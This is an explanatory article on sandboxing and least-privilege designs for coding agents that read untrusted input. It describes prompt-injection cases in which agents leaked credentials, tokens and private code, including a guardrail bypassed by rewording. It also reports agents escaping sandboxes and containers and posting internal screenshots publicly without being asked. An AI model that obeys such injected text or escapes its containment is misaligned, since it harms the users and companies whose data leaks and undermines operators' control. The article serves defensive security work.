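# Least-privilege environments for autonomous coding agents that read untrusted input

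## How a coding agent can be made to leak data

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading files, running commands and editing code with little or no step-by-step approval from a person. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are two examples. To do their job, such agents need access to private source code, and usually credentials and a network connection. They also read a lot of untrusted input, meaning text or code that someone other than the user or operator could have written, such as bug reports, web pages and the packages a project depends on. An attacker who plants the right text in that input can sometimes make the agent act against the person running it, usually to steal data. A least-privilege environment is a set of limits around the agent that leaves little data within such an attacker's reach and few ways to get it out. The limits include isolation,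 filters on outbound traffic, short-lived or withheld credentials, delayed writes, tracking of where data came from, and designs that separate the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted input.

### One run of a coding agent

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's version of the loop. A program around the model, the harness, combines the user's request and some standing instructions into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a tool call, such as a shell command to run, or a final answer for the user. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A final answer ends the run, which may include hundreds of tool calls.

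Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes what the agent typically does when asked to fix failing tests: it runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. The agent works in the user's terminal and can run any command the user can.

Appending tool output to the prompt matters for security because a file that the agent opened early in the run normally stays there, so whoever wrote the file has supplied part of the input from which the model produces its next command. Developers label each item in the prompt with a role, such as system, user or tool, which is meant to determine how much authority the text has. The model should use tool output as information and never obey it.

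### Prompt injection

Models do not reliably follow those labels, and prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in what a model reads so that it acts for the attacker instead of the user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* adds that the attacker is a third party, neither the user nor the AI. Willison, who coined the term, distinguishes it in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) from jailbreaking, in which users themselves trick a model into saying something its maker forbids. Developers who confuse the two may dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model vendor that doesn't affect them.

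Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs an attacker's text as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing commands and data to the database separately, but a language model has no such separation. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues that present defenses try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. The agency suggests thinking of the model as a "confusable deputy", a system that an outsider can manipulate into misusing its legitimate powers. It doubts that anyone will ever stop prompt injection as completely as SQL injection, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. OpenAI has similarly said that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

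*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides direct evidence that what text sounds like can outweigh its role tags inside a model. The researchers trained classifiers on the internal states of four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. The training texts were identical except for their role tags, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then wrapped the user's side of real conversations in tags that mark tool output and ran the classifiers on it. The classifiers still identified the text as the user's, with a probability of 76% to 88% depending on the model.

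The confusion also predicted leaks. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a file, Ye and colleagues kept the command fixed and varied the words around it. The success rate rose from 2% when the command registered as least like the user's to 70% when it registered as most like the user's. It is still unknown whether the largest models represent roles in the same way, because the classifiers need access to a model's internals.

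Changing a model's architecture might help it separate instructions from data. An ordinary model turns a word into the same list of numbers whether the word belongs to an instruction or to data. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes rotating the numbers for data, so that instructions and data differ from the first layer on. It reports better separation even without safety training, but this doesn't guarantee that the model will never follow instructions in the data.

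Users would not want a complete separation of instructions from data. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, note that agents often have to take up new instructions in the middle of a task. An agent summarizing one issue may find that it depends on another, and rightly read that too. A README file that explains how to run the tests is an instruction from a file, and an agent that ignored it would be a poor programmer. They argue that a useful adjustment differs from an attack in where the instruction came from and how far it changes the task, neither of which can be determined from the wording alone. They also warn against treating the model as a guard, because if it correctly refuses 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the other 1%.

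### The three conditions for a leak

Exfiltration is the movement of private data to a party not entitled to it. It is the result that an attacker hopes to get from an injection, and it does not follow automatically. A model can obey a stranger's instructions to the letter and leak nothing, because it holds nothing worth taking or has no way to send it. Willison lists three conditions that together make a leak possible:

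1. access to private data;
2. exposure to untrusted content, by any route through which an attacker's text or images could reach the model;
3. the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out.

He advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three at once, which is hard to do in coding work. The private data is the repository and any keys and tokens on the developer's machine. The agent also reads untrusted content. Course slides from UT Austin list pull requests, web pages, dependencies and stale files as sources, and GitHub (2025) warned that README files, issues and comments can trick agents into pasting credentials into tool calls. The agent can also send data out, because it needs the network to install packages and write access to a shared repository to deliver its work. It cannot fix bugs described in reports it may not read, and it often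 cannot run the tests without a network.

### Least privilege

If nobody can guarantee that the model will refuse malicious instructions, the remaining defense is to limit what it can do when it follows them. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) argued in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that every program and user should work with the fewest privileges the job requires, mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that when fewer programs have privileges, there are fewer to audit if someone misuses a privilege.

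A coding agent must read private code to fix it, so restricting its access can only partly prevent leaks. The agent also needs confinement, which is harder to achieve. "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" defines confinement as letting a borrowed program have access to data while ensuring that it cannot release the information.

Least privilege is also hard to apply to agents because, as Christodorescu and colleagues observe, an agent's needs become known only when the user states the task, and they may change with the next request. The developer of an ordinary program can list what it needs in advance because its purpose is fixed. An agent told to comment on one issue needs write access to one comment box and nothing else in the account, but in practice agents tend to get far more. Christodorescu and colleagues examined eleven real attacks and marked least privilege as violated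 in several, including leaks from Microsoft Copilot and from the coding agents Devin and Cursor.

### An example task

For example, a company might keep its product's source code in a private GitHub repository and take bug reports in a public one. A developer tells a coding agent to fix a newly reported bug. The agent reads the issue, finds the fault in the private code, installs the packages the tests need, runs the tests, pushes a branch to the private repository and posts a short reply on the public issue.

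The agent has access to two secrets. One is a cloud key, stored in a file in the developer's home directory, that gives access to the company's production servers and is unrelated to the bug. The other is a GitHub token. The agent needs a token to push the branch and post the reply, but this one also gives access to all of the company's other private repositories.

A stranger filed the report and wrote part of it for the agent rather than the developers. The attacker wants the cloud key, the token or the source code, roughly in that order of preference. All three of Willison's conditions hold, even though the developer has done nothing unusual. This task, with the same two secrets, is a fair test of any control.

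### Four outbound channels

An outbound channel is any way data can leave the environment. The example task has four, and a control that closes one may not close the others.

The simplest way for an agent to leak data is over a direct connection, by running a command that sends a cloud key to a machine the attacker owns. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) covers a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN in which a repository that looked clean led Claude Code to open a connection that gave an outsider control of the developer's machine. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like routine setup work. The employee ran it, and in 24 of 25 repeats Claude sent the machine's cloud credentials to an outside address.

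A rule that checks only destinations does not stop an agent from uploading data through a permitted service. Anthropic's Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, could reach only a short list of approved hosts, which had to include Anthropic's own service. Outside researchers placed a file with hidden instructions in a user's folder, and Claude uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's account on that service. Anthropic remarks that the sandbox worked perfectly and the data left anyway. In the example task, an attacker could use GitHub in the same way, since the agent must be able to reach it and anyone can open an account there.

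An authorized write is text that the agent has permission to post where the attacker can read it. This channel has the closest real parallels to the example. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a user who asked an agent to look at the open issues in a public repository. One issue contained malicious instructions, and the agent copied details from the user's private repositories, including a salary, into a public pull request. The researchers found no bug in GitHub's connector, and every component worked as intended.

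In July 2026, Levi's *GitLost* reported a similar result against GitHub's own automated agent, which had read access to other repositories in the same organization. A stranger with no credentials filed a public issue, and the agent replied with a public comment containing a file from a private repository. GitHub had guardrails against this, but a change of wording bypassed them. Such a leak is hard to prevent in the bug-fix task because replying on the issue is part of the job. A leaking reply goes to the same place with the same token as a legitimate one, and only the contents differ.

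The last channel is code or configuration that runs later, outside the sandbox. The agent writes a test script or a settings file into the repository, but no data leaves during the agent's run. Afterwards, a colleague's laptop or a build server runs the file with whatever secrets and network access that machine has. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports that settings stored in a repository could run commands on a developer's machine before Claude Code had asked whether to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's agreement before reading such settings. In the reported attacks, the hostile file came from an outsider, but a manipulated agent with write access could plant a similar file.

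### Other harms and other causes

A manipulated agent can do other harm besides leaking data. Saltzer and Schroeder divided security violations into unauthorized release of information, unauthorized modification and unauthorized denial of use. If the hostile bug report leads the agent to weaken a login check in its patch, that backdoor is a modification. Even the strictest network filter would not stop it, because no data leaves, so the main remedy is to review the patch. Deleting the repository would be a denial of use. Planted code that sends secrets out when it runs is first a modification and later a release, and it counts here as a leak.

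Leaks can also happen without an attacker. Anthropic divides the risks into misuse by the user (including carelessness), misbehavior by the model, and outside attack. Carelessness with a tool's defaults can do a lot of damage by itself. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the security firm Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in public repositories. The secrets were in the local files where Claude Code stores commands that users have permanently approved, and users had published those files along with their code.

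Model misbehavior means a harmful action that nobody requested. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) describes agents that posted internal images, including billing records, from more than 300 organizations. *AI Coding Agents Expose 13,000 Internal Images on GitHub* (Ticong, 2026) explains that the agents had resorted to public workarounds for sharing screenshots. As in the GitHub attacks, the agents leaked the data through an authorized write, but no hostile text was involved.

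The emailed prompt in Anthropic's exercise is a borderline case. An attacker wrote it, and Anthropic classes it as prompt injection, but the user supplied it, so it reached the model as an ordinary request. Software that scans web pages and tool results for hostile instructions would have missed it, along with the screenshots and the published approval files. Limits on the environment depend much less on the cause of a leak. If a cloud key never enters the sandbox, it cannot leak from there, whoever is at fault. The cause still matters because an attacker, unlike a careless user, will reword a blocked request and try again, as Levi did with GitHub's guardrails. A control that stops nearly every accident may therefore still fail against a deliberate attack.

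## How attack success and usefulness are measured

Judging a control requires knowing how often it stops attacks, how hard the attacker tried, and how much legitimate work the agent can still do. Researchers report a few standard rates, and small differences in what those rates count can change the result a lot.

### Four terms

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. In the bug-fix task, an attempt succeeds if the cloud key, the token or private source code reaches the stranger who filed the report. Some tests count a success as soon as the model issues the harmful command. That is reasonable for testing a model, but a fair test of an environment has to check whether the data reaches the attacker, because a network filter can block the data without changing the model's behavior.

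The task success rate is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes correctly. Researchers must measure it in the same setup as the attack success rate, because an agent could avoid leaking data by refusing to open bug reports, but then it couldn't fix the bugs. Ideally, they also measure it during attacks, since an agent may resist an attack but still abandon the user's task.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs or actions that a defense flags or blocks. Even a low rate can be a nuisance because one run may include hundreds of tool calls. If a filter blocks 1% of harmless calls, and its errors are independent, about 95% of runs with 300 harmless calls will have at least one blocked. How much this lowers task success depends on whether the agent can find another way to do the task or has to wait for a person.

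An adaptive attack is one that the attacker has designed or tuned with knowledge of the defense. A fixed list of attacks takes less effort to run and makes systems easier to compare, but a developer can train a model or write a filter against the wording on a known list. The attack success rate may then be low on that list but rise when an attacker rewrites the text. A low success rate for adaptive attacks is therefore much stronger evidence that a defense works than the same rate for fixed ones.

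### AgentDojo and SWE-bench

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, tests prompt injection in four simulated settings: an office suite with email and a calendar, a Slack workspace, a bank and a travel service. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or summarizing messages. Pairing these with attackers' goals in the same setting gives 629 attack cases. In each case, something the agent reads during the task, such as an email, contains hostile text. After each run, ordinary code checks the state of the simulated accounts to see whether the agent did the user's task and whether the attacker achieved their goal.

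This benchmark models a leak through an authorized write well, but it represents the rest of coding work poorly. The agent chooses from a fixed set of simulated tools and has no repository, shell or package installer, so nothing it writes can run later on a colleague's laptop. Researchers also can't use the benchmark to test a sandbox or an outbound filter, because it has no real processes or network traffic to restrict.

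Jimenez, Yang and colleagues built SWE-bench from 2,294 real GitHub issues in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the text of an issue and the code from before the fix, and edits the code. The benchmark then runs tests that the agent has not seen. The edit succeeds if the tests that the bug broke now pass and the tests that passed before still do.

SWE-bench's task is close to the middle of the bug-fix task, where the agent finds the fault and repairs it, but the agent doesn't have to push a branch or answer the reporter. SWE-bench has no attacker and no secret to steal, so on its own it measures only usefulness (a later variant, SWE-bench-injected, adds attacks). The projects are public and well known, so a model may have seen the fixes in training. The test environments also usually come with the dependencies installed, so cutting off the network hinders an agent very little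 on SWE-bench but may hinder it a lot in a project whose packages it must download. Developers have since moved to harder versions such as SWE-bench Pro, which is included in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1.

Evaluations often work around these gaps by taking attack success from one benchmark and task success from another. The two numbers are then measured on different tasks, so a control could appear to reduce attacks with little loss of task success even though no one has shown that it does both on the same task.

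### Repeated attempts

An attacker can file more than one bug report. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* = 0.1% and *k* = 100, this comes to about 9.5%. The attempts can be spread across many developers. Hostile text in a popular package might reach a thousand agents, and at the same rate the chance that at least one of these attacks succeeds is 63%.

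Measured rates may not follow the formula. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, Anthropic reports an attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.7 of roughly 0.1% for a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, well below the 9.5% that the formula gives. Rounding alone could explain the gap, since a true single-attempt rate of 0.06% would round to 0.1% and lead to 5.8% after 100 attempts.

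Differences between scenarios could also explain it. Suppose an attempt succeeds 1% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 0.1%, but 100 attempts succeed in only about 6.3% of scenarios, because repeated attempts make no difference in the other nine. By contrast, an attacker who learns from each refusal raises *p* with successive attempts, so the formula, which holds *p* fixed, underestimates the success rate.

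The mismatch is clearer for an older model, Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. The formula would give 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100, and rounding can't explain a gap that large. Presumably many of the scenarios were nearly immune to the attacks used. Extrapolating from a single attempt would have greatly overstated the risk here and could understate it against an attacker who learns quickly, so a buyer should ask for the success rate at the number of attempts they expect to face.

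Attack success depends on the setting at least as much as on the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment had a success rate of 0% across 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's extra safeguards. The 0% result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.5%, assuming the 200 attempts were independent.

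Later coding figures are above zero. Digital Applied (2026), citing the system card for Claude Fable 5, reports attack success rates of 0.41% for that model and 2.09% for Opus 4.8 in a test with 200 adaptive attempts per scenario. Opus 4.8 scored worse than the older Opus 4.6, probably because its test was harder. The meaning of these percentages also depends heavily on whether they count attempts or scenarios. If 0.41% of attempts succeeded, and attempts were independent, an attacker would break 56% of scenarios within 200 tries. If the attacker instead succeeded at least once in 0.41% of scenarios, every attempt would fail in more than 99% of them.

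Anthropic's models seem to be getting more resistant to prompt injection. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result until then on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark. In September it described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external benchmark of indirect injection, the kind that arrives through content the agent reads. An operator can't estimate from rankings like these how many leaks to expect. The percentages above also belong to models that Anthropic has since replaced, most recently with Fable 5.2 in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and a rate measured on one model doesn't carry over to its successor.

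### An experiment on coding agents in poisoned repositories

In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured leaks from coding agents directly. They took 20 real open-source projects in Python, JavaScript, C and Java and added code to each to read a secret and send it to an outside server. In half of the runs, the malicious code was visible in a build or test file. In the other half, that file only called a script hidden deeper in the repository.

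Before each run, the researchers planted the secret at a fixed place in an isolated container, where a mock server stood in for the attacker's machine. An attack counted as successful only if the server received a request containing the secret. A second language model, GPT-4o, read the record of each run and judged whether the agent had recognized the malicious content and either warned the user or refused to continue. The alert rate is the share of runs in which the agent did so. Two people checked 192 of these judgments. GPT-4o missed three of the 20 real alerts and wrongly reported alerts in three of the other 172 runs, a false positive rate of 1.7%.

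Zhu and colleagues kept the attacks fixed and varied the user's request and the agent's instruction files. The user asked the agent to set up the project, run its tests, fix a real bug or add a requested feature. Each request used either a neutral baseline wording or one of three styles derived from 635 real prompts posted on social media: chatty and vague, terse and incomplete, or vague and full of typos. The agent had no extra instruction files, ordinary productivity files, or productivity files plus security rules. Testing these 48 combinations on 20 projects, with two ways of hiding the code, took 1,920 runs. The main series used OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, which could run any command without approval.

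| Task | Attack success | Alerts | Task success | Task success without a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set up the project | 24.9% | 34.9% | 73.4% | 50.0% |
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% | 68.7% | 34.9% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% | 48.3% | 44.7% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% | 45.8% | 36.7% |

Agents leaked about five times as often when running tests as when fixing bugs (the abstract gives 4.5, but the rates work out to 5.3). In runs without instruction files, once the agent had read the poisoned file, the attack succeeded 51.3% of the time in test runs and 26.4% in setup, so overlooking the file more often during setup doesn't explain the gap between those two tasks. In one project, an agent doing the setup raised an alert about a suspicious installation step, while an agent running the tests treated the poisoned file as part of the test machinery and ran it. Zhu and colleagues call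 test runs a silent attack surface, which fits the high leak rate, but alerts were even rarer in the two fixing tasks, with almost none during bug fixes.

Wording had a smaller effect. The attack success rate was 25.8% with the baseline wording and 20.5% with terse requests, a difference that is only narrowly statistically significant. The paper gives two incompatible explanations. It first says that terse requests make agents explore more thoroughly and so discover the poisoned files, and later that they make agents do less. The second explanation fits the data better. In the matched pair of runs the paper describes, the agent with the terse request made 37 tool calls and ran two test commands, while the other agent made 52 calls and ran six test commands. Task success also fell with terse requests, from 62.3% to 54.7%, so the share of runs that finished the job without a leak hardly changed.

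The security rules told agents, for example, not to execute unverified code and to ask before making network requests. They raised the alert rate from 10.5% with no instruction files to 14.8%, but attacks succeeded about as often, in 22.3% of runs compared with 22.6% without instruction files. Zhu and colleagues found that the warning often came too late to stop the malicious code from running. This is a strong argument for enforcing such rules outside the model, where a connection can be blocked even if the agent doesn't notice the attack.

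Without instruction files, GPT-5.4 leaked in 22.6% of runs inside Codex but only 7.7% inside another agent, OpenCode, so the program around the model can matter as much as the model. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked in 6.6%. We can't conclude that OpenCode and Claude Code are safer for the same usefulness, because the paper's task success figures are inconsistent. Codex's success rate without instruction files is 64.3% in one table and 36.8% in another, and Claude Code is listed as completing no tasks in 610 runs, which looks more like a scoring error than a real result.

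The attacker in this experiment was stronger than the stranger in the bug-fix task because they could change any file in the repository, which a person filing an issue cannot do. The publisher of a package that the project installs has similar power. The attacker was weaker in that they used the same simple malicious code throughout and never adapted it. The code worked when the agent ran the file, as it would have if a human developer had run it, and did not depend on prompt injection. A model with perfect resistance to prompt injection could therefore still have leaked the secret.

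### What each kind of evidence can show

A controlled experiment is the best way to find causes because researchers can change one thing and hold the rest constant. Zhu and colleagues used this method to find that security rules changed the warnings but not the leaks. The measured rates are valid only for the attacks tested, and an attacker can use others.

In a red-team exercise, people employed as attackers try to break a particular system, usually adapting as they go. If they succeed, that proves a determined person can get through. If they fail, how reassuring that is depends on the time and skill they put in. Percentages from these exercises are easy to misread. Claude leaked credentials in 24 of 25 repeats of Anthropic's phishing exercise, but the repeats used one prompt that had already worked, so the figure measures how reliable that prompt was, not the share of phishing attempts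 that succeed.

Vulnerability disclosures, such as Levi's report on GitHub's agent, prove that a weakness exists but don't give an attack success rate, because researchers publish the attacks that worked and seldom count the ones that failed. A single disclosure can still show that a control, such as an allowlist of trusted destinations, doesn't make leaks impossible, as when a file left Anthropic's Cowork through a permitted service. But it can't show whether a defense makes leaks rare, which requires a measured rate.

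Production telemetry, the usage data that a vendor collects from its running product, covers far more real work than any laboratory study can. It is most useful for measuring a control's drawbacks and how people respond to it. Anthropic's telemetry showed that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which suggests that many were no longer reading them closely. Telemetry is much less useful for measuring leaks. Anthropic points out that when hostile text in a tool's output makes an agent send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorized request. A count of leaks from such logs would be too low by an unknown amount.

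Incident counts also include only what somebody noticed. The internal screenshots that agents posted to GitHub were found because they were on public pages, and a benchmark made of attacks would never have recorded them. But nobody knows the total number of agent runs among which those leaks occurred, so they can't be used to calculate the risk of a single run. An incident count might also never include a key stolen quietly through a permitted service.

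## Containers, virtual machines and operating-system sandboxes

Written security rules did little to stop leaks in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, partly because the agents had to apply the rules themselves and often warned of problems too late. A sandbox enforces limits on the files, processes and network that a program can reach. These limits apply whether or not the agent has been manipulated, and they don't depend on it noticing a problem.

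Most sandboxes rely on the kernel, the core of the operating system. To open a file, start another program or use the network, a program has to make a system call, which is a request that the kernel can refuse. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* considers it insufficient for a coding tool to check each command before running it, because coding agents run arbitrary code by design. The tool can inspect the command that starts a test script, but it can't control what the script does next. A limit in the operating system applies to the script and everything it starts. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* describes how the company built a sandbox in which its coding agent can run commands automatically but without network access, instead of writing an ever more detailed list of permitted commands.

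### What each kind of isolation shares with the host

A process sandbox, the lightest kind of isolation, runs a program directly on the developer's machine (the host) and restricts what the program can do. The usual mechanisms are Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, and Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes a sandbox that works with either. A configuration file sets which folders the program may read and write, and a proxy filters its network traffic. The program still uses the host's kernel and installed tools, and it can read any host files that the configuration does not block.

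A container gives a program its own view of the machine through namespaces, a Linux feature that bubblewrap also uses. The container has a separate file system, process list and network, and it usually starts from an image, a package of files that includes the tools it needs. A program inside can't see the host's files unless someone mounts a folder, making it appear inside the container. But the container shares the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw could let the program escape. Docker, the best-known container software, therefore blocks about 44 system calls by default. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* estimates that around 300 out of 340 remain available, and a program could still exploit a flaw in the code behind any of them.

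Operators can tighten a container further by removing administrative privileges, running the agent as an ordinary user and making the container's own files read-only. However, *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) found that capable models can escape misconfigured containers, including some with writable mounts of host folders. A model released soon afterwards saturated the paper's benchmark.

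gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel runs as an ordinary program and handles most system calls itself. An attacker would have to break gVisor first, and would even then have only limited access to the host's kernel.

A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, and processor features isolate it from the host, so a flaw in that kernel doesn't directly endanger the host. The two still share the hardware and the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine and imitates devices such as disks and network cards. Anthropic therefore cautions that a virtual machine isn't automatically more secure than gVisor. Firecracker, a hypervisor from Amazon, leaves out most of the imitated devices to give attackers less to exploit. *Tracekit Box* (2026) uses Firecracker as the strongest isolation that still starts fast enough to give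 every job its own machine.

NVIDIA's red team prefers full virtualization to gVisor, and gVisor to anything that fully shares the host's kernel. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a process sandbox as a faster alternative to containers on a developer's own machine, but it too recommends a small virtual machine when hostile programs from different customers share hardware.

### Development containers and mounts

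A development container is a container that developers use as their workspace for a project. A configuration file, usually in the repository, specifies the image, the tools and the mounts, so an editor can create the same environment on anyone's machine. Anthropic publishes a development container for Claude Code so that the agent can run without a person approving each action. Developers can discard the container and rebuild it from the file. NVIDIA recommends doing so regularly, because a long-lived sandbox collects saved credentials and code from earlier projects that an attacker could find.

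The mounts determine what an attacker can get without breaking out of the sandbox. The home directory usually contains cloud keys, SSH keys and Git passwords, but developers may want to mount all of it to keep their settings and logins. An informal survey in *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) found that having to set these up again was one of the two most common complaints among people who had used a sandbox for coding agents. Anthropic warns against mounting the folders that hold credentials, and adds that the project folder can also contain secrets, for example in `.env` files or saved package-registry tokens. A developer who mounts only the repository should check it for these first.

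Read-only mounts protect files from damage but don't prevent leaks, because an agent that can read a key can send it. The same is true of the casual mode of jai, a tool from Stanford. This mode lets the agent change files directly in the folder where the developer started it, but saves its changes to the rest of the home directory in a separate overlay. This preserves the originals if the agent deletes files there, but doesn't stop it from copying out a key.

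The mount also determines when the agent's edits reach the host. Docker offers two ways to give an agent a repository inside the same virtual machine. With a direct mount, the agent edits the developer's own files, so its changes take effect on the host at once. In clone mode, the agent can only read the original and works on a private copy, and its changes don't reach the host until the developer fetches them. The kernel boundary is equally strong in both modes, but only clone mode lets the developer review changes before they reach the host.

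### The example task in a container

Suppose the developer in the bug-fix task runs the agent in a container, mounts their home directory so that everything works as usual, and leaves the network open. The container blocks none of the four outbound channels. The agent can read the cloud key from the home directory and send it to the attacker over a direct connection. It can upload the source code to the attacker's account on GitHub or any other service. It can use the token to open the company's other private repositories and quote from them in its reply to the bug report. It can also write a file into the repository that leaks data later, when a colleague or a build server runs it. None of this requires a kernel flaw, so a virtual machine with the same mount and open network would do no better.

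Mounting only the repository helps much more. The cloud key is then outside the container, so the agent can't leak it through any channel during the run, as long as the boundary holds. This removes the attacker's preferred target with almost no drawback, because the bug fix doesn't need the key. Code in a planted file could still search for the key if it is later run on a machine that has it.

The other two targets are harder to remove. The agent can't fix the private code without reading it, and something has to authenticate the push and the reply, although the token can stay outside the sandbox. Cutting off the network would close every channel except code that runs later, but the agent could no longer install packages, push the branch or answer the reporter, so most operators compromise by using a proxy that lets some requests through. Clone mode would delay the planted file on its way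 to the developer's laptop, but not the branch the agent pushes, which a build server might run before anyone has read it.

### Anthropic's three arrangements

Willison often complains that vendors rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly, but he praised Anthropic's May 2026 account of its own as an exception. Anthropic sandboxes each of three products differently.

The first is a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, where Claude runs code for the chat product claude.ai. No code runs on the user's machine and Claude can't see the files there, so the risk to the user is small. An escape would mainly endanger Anthropic's systems and its other customers. Files in the container last for only one session, which limits its use for a developer with a large private project.

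Claude Code uses the second arrangement and runs on the developer's machine. At first it could read files freely and had to get approval before writing, running a command or using the network. Anthropic then added a process sandbox based on Seatbelt and bubblewrap, in which the agent can read files and write inside the project folder but has no network access by default.

In the bug-fix task, this default still lets the agent read the cloud key. A direct connection to the attacker would fail, but the developer has to allow access to GitHub for the push and the reply, and the agent could then leak the key in the reply. Pillar Security's *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code* advises security teams to ask whether a sandbox restricts reading or only writing. NVIDIA's red team treats network limits as mandatory and limits on reading outside the project as recommended. For an agent that has to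 post in public, limits on reading seem as important as network limits.

The third arrangement is a virtual machine on the user's computer, which Anthropic chose for Cowork. Office workers can't be expected to judge whether a shell command is safe, as developers usually can, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that doesn't depend on the user's judgment. The virtual machine has access to only two folders on the host, the one the user selected and Claude's own settings folder. Two of its six isolation mechanisms operate outside the guest's kernel, so they would keep working if the agent took complete control of the guest.

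Cowork originally ran the harness, which runs the agent loop, inside the virtual machine too. This was more secure than Claude Code's design, in which a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command. A persuasive injection or a careless click can lead that process to run a command without the sandbox, whereas Cowork had no outside process that could grant exceptions. But when the virtual machine failed to start, the agent failed too and couldn't help the user. Anthropic therefore moved the loop to the host and kept only code execution inside the virtual machine. Claude can now respond to the user and help find the fault when the virtual machine crashes.

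Anthropic says that the move had minimal security impact because the virtual machine still restricts which files and network the agent's code can reach. That seems right for code, but the virtual machine now contains less of the product. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers, the connectors that give an agent extra tools, out of the virtual machine because they were hard to audit there and some needed to reach databases or other programs on the host. It now treats them like any other software that a user installs, and administrators decide which to permit. NVIDIA's red team would prefer connectors and file-editing tools to run inside the sandbox too, since parts of an agent that run outside make the sandbox easier to bypass.

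Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without permission to delete. The last option lets the agent produce files in a folder of documents without being able to erase the ones already there. The choice affects leaks mainly because a read-only mount keeps planted files off the host. A symbolic link, which is a file that points to another location, can sit inside a permitted folder and lead outside it. Anthropic found that the software has to follow the link before checking the path.

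Isolation also makes the agent harder for a company's security staff to monitor. Many companies install endpoint detection software, which checks the processes on each computer for signs of an attack. This software can detect Cowork's virtual machine as a single process but can't monitor what happens inside it. Administrators can retrieve event logs from Cowork afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. A company whose rules require live monitoring might reasonably prefer weaker isolation that allows it.

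Anthropic reports that the hypervisor, gVisor and the system-call filters held across the three products, and that the failures were in parts it had written itself, such as the proxy that let files out of Cowork. This is good evidence for using established isolation software, but the boundary's strength may still matter. In the case that Prasakis cites, OpenAI's agents found and combined several vulnerabilities to escape their sandbox, reached the internet and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

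### Permission prompts

Anthropic built the local sandbox because permission prompts had stopped working well. Within weeks of the launch, it saw signs of approval fatigue, with users paying less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. The 93% approval rate alone doesn't prove that people had stopped reading, because most commands an agent proposes are harmless and a careful user would approve most of them too.

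Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, and they also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have switched from checking each step to stepping in when something looked wrong. This may be a sensible way to catch an agent that is gradually straying from its task, but it is a poor defense against leaks, because a single command can send out a key before anyone can react.

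Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use, though other teams may see a different reduction. At that rate, a run that used to stop for approval 50 times would stop about eight times. Users might read the remaining prompts more carefully, but Anthropic doesn't give a separate approval rate for them. It also doesn't compare task success with and without the sandbox, so it's unclear whether the agent completes as many tasks.

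### Start-up time and compatibility

Isolation can slow an agent when it starts and while it runs. Wang and Zheng found that a trivial command took about 6 milliseconds in Sandlock and 44 times as long in Docker. The other start-up times below are approximate figures they list for comparison but did not benchmark themselves. The gVisor slowdown figures come from Anthropic.

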